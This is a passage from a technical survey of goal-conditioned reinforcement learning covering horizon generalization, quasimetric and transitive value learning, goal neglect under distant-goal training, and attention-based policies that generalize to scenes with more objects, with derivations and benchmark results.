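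Myers and colleagues use the successor distance from a state s to a goal g. They divide how often an agent will be at g if it starts there by how often it will be at g if it starts at s, discounting later visits, and take the logarithm. The distance is the smallest value that any policy gives. In a deterministic environment where the shortest route takes k steps, it equals k·log(1/γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it is proportional to the number of steps.

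A quasimetric policy chooses the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance:

π_d(s,g) = the action a that minimizes d(s,a,g)

Such a policy can always be planning invariant. Suppose w lies on a shortest route from s to g, and action a is the best first move toward w. Taking a and continuing through w to g gives a trip of length d(s,a,w) + d(w,g). This equals d(s,g), the shortest possible length, so a is also a best first move toward g. Two actions can tie for best, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so the theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking ties gives the same action for both goals.

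### The doubling argument

Myers and colleagues define horizon generalization as the property that success on all nearby goals implies success on all distant ones. Their proof for quasimetric policies starts with a policy that acts optimally for every goal less than some distance c away, then extends this to farther goals by repeatedly doubling the distance.

Take c to be 20 centimeters and put the target 35 centimeters away. Some waypoint on the shortest route is less than 20 centimeters from both the block and the target. By planning invariance, the policy makes the same first push for the target as for the waypoint. That push is optimal because the waypoint is within the practised distance. The block is now closer to the target, and the same reasoning applies to the next push. The policy is therefore optimal for every target less than 40 centimeters away. Repeating the argument with 40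 in place of 20 extends this to 80 centimeters, more than enough for the arm's far target at 50 centimeters. After n rounds, the policy is optimal for every goal in

D_n(s) = {g : d(s,g) < c·2ⁿ}

and enough rounds cover every goal the agent can reach. Myers and colleagues extend the proof to environments with chance by using probability distributions over waypoints.

The argument requires the policy to succeed already on nearby goals everywhere, because the waypoint may lie anywhere along the route and each later step starts from somewhere new. The arm described earlier never made short trips in the middle of the table, so repeating the argument cannot show that it will move a block across. The theorem covers new pairs of familiar states, and Myers and colleagues explicitly leave unseen states aside. It therefore does not cover the agent on the half circle, whose training data included hardly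 any downward movement.

Without planning invariance, a policy that reaches nearby goals can still fail on farther ones. To prove this, Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal up to H steps away but makes a wrong first move toward one goal at H + 1 steps. The same policy makes the right move when given a waypoint on the way to that goal. This is a pure case of entangled goal encoding, and searching for subgoals while acting could work around it.

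The proof also assumes exact distances. Its quasimetric policy follows the shortest distance that any policy could achieve, but a real agent has to learn distances from data. The triangle inequality prevents a long distance from exceeding the sum of the short ones along the way, but it sets no comparable lower bound. A network could learn every short distance in a winding corridor correctly and still underestimate the long path between two points on opposite sides of a wall, which would lead an agent relying on that estimate to head for the wall.

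### How far imperfect generalization reaches

Learned policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after a doubling. If an agent reaches 80 percent of goals at 10 meters and 40 percent at 20 meters, η is 0.5.

To turn this into a measure of range, take the largest distance at which the agent always succeeds as one unit. If η stays the same at every doubling, success is η at distance 2, η² at distance 4 and η³ at distance 8. The reach is the area under the curve of success against distance. The first unit contributes 1. Success never rises with distance, so between 1 and 2 it is at least η, between 2 and 4 at least η², and between 4 and 8 at least η³. In the worst case, the reach is

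1 + η(2−1) + η²(4−2) + η³(8−4) + … = 1 + η[1 + 2η + (2η)² + …] = 1 + η/(1−2η)

for η below 1/2. With η = 0.1, the reach is 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125, hardly more than that of an agent that fails on every goal beyond the first unit. With η = 0.4, it is 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3. Each band of distances is twice as wide as the one before, while success in it is smaller by the factor η, so its contribution changes by a factor of 2η. At η = 1/2 the contributions stop shrinking and the reach becomes infinite.

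An agent can have an infinite reach and still fail on almost every very distant goal. At 32 times the practised distance, an agent with η = 0.5 succeeds on only about 3 percent of goals, and one with η = 0.8 succeeds on 33 percent. The formula assumes that η never changes, but experiments can check this over only a few doublings of distance.

### Measurements in mazes and on simulated robots

Myers and colleagues began with a maze small enough for a table to hold a separate distance for each pair of positions. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14 percent of all start-goal pairs. One policy followed the average travel times in the recordings. A second policy followed distances that they had corrected by repeatedly replacing each d(s,g) with the smallest sum d(s,w) + d(w,g) over all intermediate positions w, until nothing changed. This procedure is close to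 Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, and the resulting policy generalized nearly perfectly to distant goals. Adding a planner that supplied waypoints did not improve this policy, as the theory predicts.

They then replaced the table with neural networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match a state and action with the states that later followed them. The networks differed in their critic, the part that estimates the distance to the goal. Critics that measured the straight-line (L2) distance between two learned encodings had an η of about 0.5, the threshold for infinite reach. An ordinary network without a built-in distance did worse. A quasimetric critic called CMD-1 did best, with an η of about 0.8.

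Across these methods, the policies that gained least from planning also tended to generalize best. The exception was a policy that moved at random. Its actions don't depend on the goal, so waypoints can't change its behavior, and it is perfectly planning invariant. But it often misses even nearby goals. Planning invariance is therefore useful only in an agent that can already reach nearby goals.

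The next tests used simulated robots with many joints. The team trained an ant on open ground with goals at most 10 meters from the start, then tested it on goals farther away. Both the learning algorithm and the type of critic affected how quickly success fell with distance, and no method generalized perfectly. The team also trained an ant in an S-shaped corridor and a humanoid, again with goals within 10 meters. For these two, it measured the fraction of success that remained when the distance doubled from 5 to 10 meters, from 15 to 30 and from 25 to 50. The quasimetric critic generalized better than the L2 critic in both environments. Only the two longer comparisons test extrapolation, because 5 and 10 meters are both within the training range. The fraction can also be high when both success rates are low.

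Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite on their box-moving boards, where a quasimetric critic learned more slowly and generalized worse than an L2 critic. Every trip on these boards takes the same number of steps in either direction, and they suspect that treating the two directions separately complicated the critic unnecessarily. If so, the advantage of quasimetric critics depends on the task.

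Other methods can also lead to planning invariance. Myers and colleagues point to C-Planning, an earlier method that used waypoints while the agent gathered its training data. Afterwards, its policy did about as well without waypoints as with them, which suggests that training with waypoints had made the planner unnecessary. They also measured temporal-difference errors, the differences between an estimate and the estimate one step later. In an S-shaped maze, the critic that generalized better to distant goals had smaller temporal-difference errors throughout training, although neither critic was trained to reduce them.

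### Carrying values over thousands of steps

The value of a long route is hard to learn even when the data contain everything needed for it. In temporal-difference learning, an error in one estimate passes into the next, and the estimate for a goal 3,000 steps away depends on a chain of 3,000 updates. Learning from the total length of recorded trips avoids this chain, but those lengths vary a lot and include every detour.

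Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, shorten the chain by splitting trips in two. In an environment without chance, the value of a goal k steps away is γᵏ, so adding two distances means multiplying two values. If a waypoint is three steps away and the goal is five steps beyond it, the value is γ³ · γ⁵ = γ⁸. For states i, k and j in order along one trajectory, the update is

Q(sᵢ,aᵢ,sⱼ) ← Q(sᵢ,aᵢ,sₖ) · Q(sₖ,aₖ,sⱼ)

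An asymmetric loss gives more weight to waypoints that yield high values. If each split falls near the middle, a trip of 3,000 steps needs about 12 rounds of combining segments instead of 3,000. Park and colleagues proved that the number of rounds still grows only logarithmically with the trip's length when the waypoints are random.

They compared methods on the giant humanoid maze and on two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons to switch lights. Each dataset had about a billion transitions. The table shows success rates in percent.

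| Method | Humanoid maze | Puzzle with 4×5 buttons | Puzzle with 4×6 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |
| Learning from recorded trip lengths | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Contrastive learning | 62 | 1 | 0 |
| One-step temporal differences | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Quasimetric learning (QRL) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The new update clearly helped on the puzzles. In the maze it only tied with a much simpler method, learning from recorded trip lengths. Temporal-difference learning over several steps also matched it, once the team tuned the number of steps for each task.

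These scores are evidence about long horizons more than about stitching. Transitive RL takes its waypoints only from the trajectory that contains the start and the goal, so the update never joins two trajectories. Any stitching has to come from the network generalizing across similar states. When Park and colleagues tried random waypoints from elsewhere in the data, performance fell substantially. Most such states are not on the way to the goal, and a learner that searches among them for the highest value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Earlier methods that searched this widely scored close to zero on all three tasks. *GTRL* (2026) continues this work by grounding the divide-and-conquer estimates in temporal differences.

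Another limitation of Transitive RL is that it assumes an action always has the same result. If a push gets a block over a ridge one time in ten, a learner that favors the highest recorded values can treat that rare success as the normal result. Park and colleagues leave open how to learn unbiased values with this method when outcomes are random.

Zheng and colleagues combine longer updates with a quasimetric critic. Their critic encodes each state as a list of numbers in several blocks. For two states x and y, each block contributes the largest value of max(0, xₘ − yₘ) plus the ordinary distance between the two lists. The max term depends on the order of x and y, so the distance from x to y can differ from the distance from y to x. Both terms obey the triangle inequality, so the whole distance does too, whatever the network has learned. Training picks a waypoint a random number of steps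 ahead on a recorded trajectory, with many short jumps and some long ones. It then sets the goal's value from the current state equal to its discounted value from the waypoint.

The long jumps were essential. On the giant humanoid maze with short training trips, the full method scored 26.5 percent, compared with 0 when every jump was fixed at one step and 1.7 percent when every jump was fixed at 50. The triangle inequality alone evidently doesn't produce good estimates of long distances, which fits QRL's poor results. Zheng and colleagues also train the critic so that the best available action adds no distance. Versions without this term, or with a substitute, scored between 8 and 11 percent. The paper's theorem states only that the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, and it applies only to small environments in which the data cover every state and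 action.

To test greater distances, the team built an ant maze 50 percent larger than any in OGBench, where a crossing can take 4,000 steps. The training trips covered only 4 meters. Of the four methods they compared across maze sizes, theirs was the only one to reach any goal in the new maze.

They also tried the new method on a real robot arm, using recordings of single tasks such as putting a banana on a plate. In each test, the arm received one image of the finished scene and had to do up to four such tasks in a row, although no recording combined them. Some competing methods did about as well on single tasks, but as the sequences grew longer, the other methods fell behind while the new one kept making relatively good progress. The two hardest tests were placing four objects, and opening a drawer and putting a mushroom inside. Only the new method and TRA, an earlier method built for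 combining tasks, ever completed them.

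## Why training on distant goals can make a policy ignore its goal

Training on more distant goals, which hindsight relabeling can easily supply, is an obvious remedy for an agent that fails on goals farther away than any it practised. But Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that this training can also make a policy worse at reaching nearby goals, apparently because the policy responds less to whatever goal it receives.

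The name distinguishes this effect from an older "curse of horizon", to which *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) attributes the poor results of many offline methods on long tasks. The older curse makes distant goals hard to learn, partly because errors build up over long chains of value updates, whereas the new one also affects goals only a few steps away.

### Separating three horizons

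Reaching a distant goal takes more correct actions in a row, and the goal is an unfamiliar input unless training included distant goals. The success rate can't show whether an agent failed because the task was too long or because training had damaged the policy. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate three distances. The training horizon is the distance to the goals used in training. The evaluation horizon is the distance from the start of the test to its final goal. The planning horizon is the distance to the goal that the policy receives at each moment of the test.

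Normally the policy receives the final goal, so the planning and evaluation horizons are equal. The experiment separated them with an oracle, a planner with access to the best route. If the final goal is 500 steps away, the oracle can give the policy the state 10 steps ahead on that route as a subgoal, then the state 10 steps after that, and so on. Every policy then faces the same tasks with equally close subgoals, so differences in success between policies can't be due to some having harder goals.

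The team varied the training goals in three ways. One set of policies trained on goals at random distances up to a fixed maximum. A second set trained on goals drawn from a geometric distribution, which favors near goals but includes far ones, and the team gradually shifted the distribution toward far goals. For a third set, the team replaced 25, 50 or 75 percent of the goals with unrelated states from elsewhere in the data. The team tested the policies on OGBench tasks with two, three and four cubes and on a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons.

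Cloned policies got much worse as their training goals moved farther away, even though the test subgoals stayed equally close. Policies trained with learned values also got worse, but by a smaller amount that depended on the training objective and network type. Distance alone doesn't explain the pattern, because some policies trained with geometric sampling stayed strong even though their training included distant goals, while unrelated goals lowered success for every method.

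### What a goal reveals about the next action

Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to how little a distant goal reveals about the next action. They measure this with the conditional mutual information between the action A and the goal G, given the state S:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G)

H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the recorded action when only the current state is known, and H(A|S,G) is the uncertainty when the goal is also known. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

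Suppose a script moves a red, a green and a blue cube, each to its own place on the table, and always picks at random among the cubes it hasn't moved yet. The first choice is equally likely to be any of the three, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A goal recorded after the first move shows which cube went first, so it gives all 1.58 bits. A goal recorded after the second move shows two displaced cubes. Either could have gone first, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so this goal gives only 0.58 bits. The final arrangement is the same for all six possible orders, so it gives no information about the first choice.

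The final arrangement still shows where each cube belongs, which matters once the arm holds one. If the script had stacked the cubes, the arrangement would also reveal something about the order in which they were moved. When different first actions lead to the same later state, which Zhou and colleagues call merging, that state doesn't show which action was taken. Merging also happens when an agent corrects a mistake, because the later state no longer shows whether the mistake occurred. In the OGBench cube data, the arm moves cubes at random, so later moves can erase the traces of earlier ones.

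The general result is that information about the action can't increase as the goal moves later in the recording. Take a near state X and a later state Y. The information that X and Y together give about the action can be split in two ways:

I(A;X|S) + I(A;Y|S,X) = I(A;Y|S) + I(A;X|S,Y)

If the action affects Y only through X, then Y adds no information about the action once X is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A;X|S) is at least as large as I(A;Y|S). The two are equal if no merging occurs between X and Y.

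The proof assumes that the policy that produced the recordings is Markovian, meaning it chooses each action from the current state alone. Park and colleagues collected the standard manipulation data in OGBench with non-Markovian policies, whose random errors persist from one step to the next. A later state can then carry some information about an earlier action that the state in between lacks. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the datasets used in the experiments, although merging is common in them.

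### From missing information to a neglected goal

Distant goals carry less information, but that alone doesn't mean a policy will fail on near ones. If training draws goals equally from the arrangements after the first, second and third moves, a third of the examples still show exactly which cube was moved first. A perfect learner would follow those goals and choose at random only when given the final arrangement.

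Cloning minimizes the average of −log π(a|s,g). A policy that ignores the goal can reach a loss of H(A|S) at best, while one that uses the goal can reach H(A|S,G). The difference, I(A;G|S), is the most that using the goal can lower the loss. In the cube example, this gain is 1.58 bits if every goal comes from after the first move, averages 0.72 bits if the three kinds of goal are equally common, and is zero if every goal is the final arrangement. As the gain shrinks, a network is more likely to learn a rule that relies on the current state, and the same network then has to handle nearby goals as well.

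A cloned policy might also fail because it averages the possible actions. If the red, green and blue cubes are equally likely to be moved first, a network that outputs one average movement could reach for a point between them. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the cloned policies also did badly with flow matching, a generative method that can represent several distinct choices.

### Why learned values reduce the damage

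A value learner has a second source of information about the goal. Zhou and colleagues analyze a policy π* that starts from the recorded actions and favors those with a higher value Q, in proportion to exp(Q/α). They compare it with β(a|s), the distribution of recorded actions when the goal is ignored:

E[ TV(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[ Δ_Q² ] / (8α²) + I(A;G|S)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. It runs from 0, when the policies are identical, to 1. Δ_Q is the gap between the highest and lowest values among the recorded actions, and the temperature α sets how strongly values affect the choice of action. The mutual information is in nats here, so the 1.58 bits from the cube example become 1.10 nats.

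The proof compares π* with β by comparing each with the relabeled recordings. Weighting actions by exp(Q/α) changes little if their values are nearly equal, so in that case π* is close to the relabeled recordings. The average relative entropy between the relabeled recordings and β is the mutual information. The triangle inequality combines the two comparisons.

Plain cloning doesn't use values, so only the information term is left. If every goal is the final arrangement, that term is zero and the cloned policy has to choose its first cube exactly as β does. If every goal comes from after the first move, the right-hand side is 1.10, which sets no limit because the left-hand side can never exceed 1. A high bound allows a policy to use its goal but doesn't guarantee that it will.

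The value term shrinks with distance too. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. But for nearby goals, the values separate good actions from bad ones, even where the recordings provide little information. Training therefore still favors a policy that responds to the goal, which probably explains why value-based policies lost less in the oracle test.

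Learned values don't always preserve the information that a policy needs. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of whole numbers that can step left or right. The value of a goal depends only on its distance from the agent, |s − g|, so a network can predict every value perfectly from that distance. But a policy that receives only the distance can't tell a goal one step to the left from a goal one step to the right.

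An encoding Z is action-sufficient if I(A;G|S,Z) = 0, meaning that once the state and Z are known, the full goal adds no information about the best action. If the left and right goals are equally likely, the goal in the data carries one bit about the action, but the agent's distance encoding discards all of it.

Hyeon and colleagues also gave policies exact subgoals from an optimal route, using the OGBench cubes, and found a similar problem. Policies that used a goal encoding learned from values succeeded much less often than policies that learned the encoding along with their actions. The value estimates rose correctly along the route, so poor value learning wasn't the cause. In hierarchical agents, which pass encoded subgoals from one network to another, the lower policy may therefore be unable to use its goal even when the values are accurate.

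### Measuring sensitivity to the goal

Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution and is hard to measure in a trained network. Zhou and colleagues instead measured how much the action changes when the inputs change slightly. If μ(s,g) is the policy's average action, its state and goal Jacobians are the tables of derivatives

J(s) = ∂μ/∂s and J(g) = ∂μ/∂g

A policy with a large goal Jacobian changes its action a lot when the goal moves slightly. The team summed the absolute derivatives in the goal and state Jacobians and calculated the goal's share of the total, using 1,024 random state-goal pairs at each distance. As the training goals moved farther away, the goal's share fell and the state's share rose. This happened with both cloning and value learning, at every distance tested, including the nearest goals. In cloned policies, sensitivity to the goal collapsed. Mixing in unrelated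 goals also lowered it.

The measure only reflects the effect of small changes in the goal, so it can be low even for a policy that depends entirely on its goal. For example, under the ideal rule from the half-circle task, clip(g − s, −1, 1), the vertical part of the action from the center is +1 for the goal (0,10) and −1 for (0,−10). Because of the clipping, moving either goal slightly up or down doesn't change the action, and the corresponding derivative is zero. Low sensitivity can also be correct. Before a robot has grasped a cube, a small change in the cube's target shouldn't affect the robot's movements. Loss of sensitivity to nearby goals is suspicious, because the right action for them often does depend on small differences in the goal.

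### Copying a short-horizon teacher

The team changed the policy's sensitivity directly to test whether it affects success. Simple penalties on the size of the state Jacobian helped a little on easy tasks. But a uniform penalty makes the policy less sensitive to everything in the scene, including the cube it is about to grasp.

Zhou and colleagues therefore used a second policy as a teacher. They built on SAW, which Zhou and Kao (2025) introduced in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* to train a single policy on distant goals. SAW first learns a value function, then trains the teacher only on nearby goals, which are 10 steps ahead in the cube tasks. The student receives a distant goal g while the teacher receives a waypoint w from the same recording, and training pulls the student's actions toward the teacher's. Training gives more weight to waypoints that make more progress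 toward g. Like horizon generalization, the method assumes that a good action for the waypoint is also good for the goal.

The new method, Sobolev bootstrapping, also makes the student copy how the teacher's actions change with the state. It minimizes

E[ exp(V(w,g) − V(s,g)) · ‖J_student(s) − J_teacher(s)‖² ]

The name comes from Sobolev training, in which a network learns to match another function's derivatives as well as its outputs. The student copies only the state Jacobian, because the two policies receive different goals. The table gives success rates in percent on some of the 16 OGBench tasks.

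| Task | SAW | SAW with Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 72 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 3 |
| Scene with drawer, window and buttons | 63 | 74 |
| Button puzzle, 3×3 | 9 | 15 |
| Button puzzle, 4×4 | 26 | 41 |
| Giant maze, ant | 73 | 87 |
| Giant maze, humanoid | 35 | 39 |

On the three-cube task, three other long-horizon methods scored at most 11 percent with the same standard data. The small puzzle is an exception to SAW's good results. SAW scored 15 percent there, while GCIQL, an ordinary value learner, scored 95 percent, so something other than goal neglect must be limiting SAW on that task.

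The gains were larger still when the robot had to move a single cube and leave the others alone. With three cubes on the table, success rose from 18 to 74 percent, and with four it rose from 2 to 35 percent. The better of the two simple penalties reached 24 percent with three cubes and 2 percent with four. These policies had trained with the same number of cubes, so the extra cubes were familiar distractions.

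Measurements for each cube suggest why the attempt without Sobolev bootstrapping failed at the first cube. The policy's actions were sensitive to all three cubes at once, whereas with Sobolev bootstrapping they were sensitive mainly to the cube to be moved at each stage. The same contrast appeared along a scripted, successful route, so it wasn't just because one policy got further than the other. The student also became more sensitive to the goal, although the added term doesn't include the goal Jacobian.

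### How far this supports a causal reading

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team changed how policies responded to their inputs, and success rose. Network size doesn't explain the gain. The teacher was normally smaller than the student, but when both had the same design, the three-cube score was still 30 percent. The gain also didn't depend on one well-chosen weight for the new term. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave 9, 30 and 23 percent, compared with 4 percent without the term.

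The team changed sensitivity to the state, however, and the rise in goal sensitivity was a by-product. Copying derivatives also gives the student more information than copying actions alone, since it learns how the teacher would act in slightly different states. That could improve performance even if the goal input had nothing to do with the original problem. There is good evidence that copying a short-horizon teacher's sensitivity to the state helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by restoring goal sensitivity.

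Results were mixed when the team added Sobolev bootstrapping to another method, RIS, which trains a network to propose waypoints instead of taking them from the recordings. Success rose from 21 to 47 percent in the large humanoid maze, stayed at 3 percent with three cubes, and fell from 81 to 59 percent with one cube. Zhou and colleagues suggest that poor waypoints can make the student copy misleading derivatives. If so, restoring sensitivity helps only when the teacher is given a sensible subgoal.

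The original decline may also have happened because the policy got little practice with nearby goals, the kind the oracle supplies. If training draws goals evenly from the next 500 steps, only 2 percent of them lie within 10 steps. Mixing in unrelated goals reduces this practice further. Lack of practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because value-based policies declined less than cloned ones as training goals became more distant. But the oracle test doesn't separate the effect of too little practice from that of the loss of information.

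Cloning on distant goals may also teach a policy worse actions, in addition to weakening its response to its goal. Zhou and Kao had earlier asked why HIQL, a hierarchical method with a low-level policy trained on nearby subgoals, does so well. One known reason is that values for nearby goals give a clearer signal. When they gave a single policy this signal by judging its actions against nearby subgoals, success in the large ant maze rose from 16 to 55 percent, still well below HIQL's 90 percent. They attributed the remaining gap to the data, because a recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach a state shortly afterwards than one much later.

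### Related forms of goal neglect

A goal can also become uninformative because the current state already reveals it. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained on many tasks were often hard to redirect from one task to another, and that this was associated with little overlap between the training trajectories of different tasks. If each task has its own set of states, a policy can infer the task from the state and gains little from using the goal. *LangForce* (2026) and *APT* (2026) derive the corresponding result for spoken or written instructions that are predictable from the scene. Merging instead removes information because many routes lead to the same goal.

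Robots can also ignore goals they generate themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied policies in which one network generates a video of the next few seconds and another turns it into movements. In one test with a new combination of familiar objects, the generated video was correct, but the robot followed a trajectory it had learned in training.

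They measured how much attention the action network paid to the imagined frames relative to the current one. This ratio was higher in successful episodes, although it fell during grasping, as it should, because the present position matters most then. Strengthening the influence of the instruction and the imagined plan whenever the ratio rose above its starting value raised average success on new combinations only from 55.7 to 59.4 percent. Using the plan better at test time evidently recovers only part of what the robot loses on such tasks.

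Another approach is to consider several actions at once, since a sequence of actions carries at least as much information about the goal as a single action does. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to pick out the true future state from a batch of candidates. Most of its accuracy came from the current state alone. Knowing one action added about 4.5 percentage points, and knowing 30 added about 9.5. But success on the robot task peaked at about 72 percent with 5 actions and fell almost to zero with 30, because training a policy to produce such long sequences was hard. When Korniak and colleagues transferred what the 30-action critic had learned to a 5-action critic, success recovered to about 50 percent.

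A designer can also keep the policy's goals close and leave the long route to another part of the system. *π0.7* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a large robot policy that can take images of subgoals as input. Three quarters of the real subgoal images in training come from the next four seconds, and the rest from the end of the current stage of the task. When the robot uses subgoal images, a separate model supplies a new one at least every four seconds. The policy trained much faster with these images, because choosing an action became close to inferring the movement between two images.

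## Scenes with more objects than in training

Adding a block to the table makes the task longer, and for many policies it also makes the input the wrong size. A policy for three blocks might read a list of 12 numbers, with two coordinates for each block and two for each target. The first layer of an ordinary network has separate weights for each place in that list. A fourth block and its target add four numbers that have no weights, so the network can't run. For this reason, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*, had to retrain their ordinary network for every stack size from two to nine blocks.

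A designer could reserve spare places in the list and fill them with zeros during training. The network would then accept a fourth block, but the first-layer weights for that block would still have their random starting values, because the update to each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and those inputs were always zero during training.

A camera image has the same size however many objects it shows, so a policy that takes images can accept scenes with more objects, but it can still fail to learn to handle them. In *EC-Diffuser*, Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) trained a policy called VQ-BeT on images that an encoder had compressed without separating the objects. It succeeded 93 percent of the time with one cube, 5 percent with two and less than 1 percent with three, even though training and test scenes had the same number of cubes.

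A list also imposes an order that the task doesn't have. Swapping the first two blocks, together with their targets, changes the list but not the right action. Six blocks can appear in 720 orders, and an ordinary network has to learn from data that all of them describe the same scene. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output for every order by design, just as other networks have symmetry under rotations and translations built in.

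### Networks over sets and graphs

The simplest permutation-invariant network applies one function v to each object and averages the results:

Q(s₁,…,s_N) = (1/N) · [v(s₁) + … + v(s_N)]

The average of v over the objects in a scene can be computed for any number of objects, and if v is accurate to within ε for each object, so is the average. But v is computed for each block separately, so the average can't represent one block obstructing another.

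In a graph network, each object is a node that sends a message to every other node. Each node weights the messages it receives by relevance and adds them up. All the nodes share the same functions, so an extra object needs no extra parameters. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) used three rounds of messages to control a simulated arm that builds towers. The policy set the gripper's movement and the opening of its fingers at every step. It learned by reinforcement learning with hindsight relabeling, starting with one block and moving on to more as it improved. It built towers of four, five and six blocks with success rates of 93, 84 and 75 percent. With a single round of messages, the success rate for six blocks was only 40 percent.

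After learning to stack N blocks, the policy could stack N + 1 without further training, but success dropped sharply for taller towers. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because taller towers are harder to keep stable, and the policy did better when the extra blocks went into several towers instead of one. Only some of its failures with six and seven blocks fit this explanation. In those attempts, the tower toppled and the arm ran out of time while rebuilding it. In others, the arm knocked blocks off the table, or moved back and forth without picking up a block close to the base of the tower.

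Two years later, Lin and colleagues got much further with a graph network trained to imitate 20 demonstrations with three or four blocks. It filled 85 to 100 percent of the goals with nine blocks, depending on the type of graph network, and averaged 75 percent in tests with up to 40 blocks.

The policy's task was easier because it chose only which object to move and which goal to put it in, while a ready-made routine did the reaching, grasping and placing. The input also marked which goals were already filled. A rule such as "take the highest block and put it in the lowest free goal" is the same for 4 blocks as for 40, whereas a policy that controls the gripper directly also has to learn to avoid disturbing a growing tower.

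The supervision also differed. When the team used reinforcement learning with the same inputs and actions, its graph network scored only 57 percent with three blocks, or 67 percent when the number of blocks increased gradually. Performance got worse with more blocks, even though this training included stacks of up to nine. The easy set of actions was therefore not enough on its own. But these networks had only 16,000 interactions with the simulator, compared with about 30 million for the tower-building policy of 2019, so the comparison favors imitation. An analysis found that the network trained by reinforcement learning relied almost entirely on block height, while the network trained by imitation also used the marks for unfilled goals.

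The two studies also measured success differently. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026), which compares published results, notes that the imitation-trained network's score is the fraction of goals filled. A score of 75 percent on a 40-block task would leave ten goals empty, which the 2019 study would have counted as a failure. Among methods that learn the manipulation itself and have a goal for every object, the comparison found no whole-task success rates for more than eight objects.

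### The Entity Interaction Transformer

Both graph networks received exact object positions. In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) wanted a policy that could handle extra cubes from camera images alone. They first trained a separate model, without labels, to break an image into 24 "particles". Each particle describes a small region with ten numbers for its position, size, depth, transparency and appearance. A particle may cover a cube, part of the arm or nothing important. The data does not show which particles match between the current and goal images, or between the two camera views.

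The policy, called the Entity Interaction Transformer, processes these particles by attention. Each particle i produces a query qᵢ, and each particle j that it can attend to produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output for particle i is a weighted average of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 however many particles there are, and reordering the particles reorders the outputs in the same way.

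The particles from both camera views enter as one set, each with a learned tag for its view. In the first layer, they attend to each other, so the particle for a red cube can encode that a blue cube is next to it. In the second layer, the queries come from the current scene and the keys and values from the goal images, so the red cube's particle can attend to the red particle in the goal image and receive its target position. In the third layer, the scene particles attend to each other again, now with information about their targets, so the red cube's particle can encode, for example, that the blue cube is in its path. In the fourth layer, a single learned query attends to all the particles and pools them into one fixed-length list of numbers, which an ordinary network turns into a gripper movement. The value network has the same design but adds the action to the set as one more particle.

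An earlier method called SMORL picks one goal object at a time and learns to move it without modeling how the objects interact. Given exact positions and three cubes with random targets, the new design scored 98 percent and SMORL 93 percent. When the targets were next to each other, the new design scored 96 percent and SMORL 72 percent, which suggests that attention among the objects helps when cubes can get in each other's way.

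### An error bound for extra objects

Haramati and colleagues also asked under what conditions a value network of this kind remains accurate with more objects. They assume that the ideal value function has the form

Q*(s₁,…,s_N,a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ α*(sᵢ,sⱼ,a) v*(sⱼ,a) / Σⱼ α*(sᵢ,sⱼ,a) ]

The function v* gives a value to each object separately, and α* sets how relevant object j is to object i. This structure suits tasks that repeat a similar procedure for each object, such as pushing cubes to separate targets.

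Suppose the learned function Q̂ has the same form. For every number of objects from 1 to M, its values are within ε of the ideal ones and its attention weights, after division by their sum, are within δ. With M + k objects, where k runs from 1 to M − 1, the theorem gives

|Q̂ − Q*| ≤ 3ε + δ · (3(M + k) + 2)/(1 − γ)

The bound grows linearly with the number of extra objects, and the proof requires k to be less than M. An example with M = 3 training cubes and k = 2 extra cubes shows why. To analyze what cube 1 attends to, the proof splits the five cubes into two groups, one with cubes 1, 2 and 3 and the other with cubes 1, 4 and 5. Neither group has more than three cubes, so the accuracy from training applies to both. Cube 1 is in both groups, so the proof subtracts it once, and each of the three pieces contributes one ε. A third extra cube would give the second group four cubes, so the argument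 covers at most five cubes in total.

The guarantee is also weak within its range. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). For five cubes, the factor on δ is 17/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once the attention weights are off by 1/17, or about 6 percentage points. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the highest possible value, the weights would have to be accurate to about 0.6 points, even with ε at zero. The real network also has more layers than the formula describes. The theorem is a reason to choose attention, but it can't guarantee that a trained agent will perform well.

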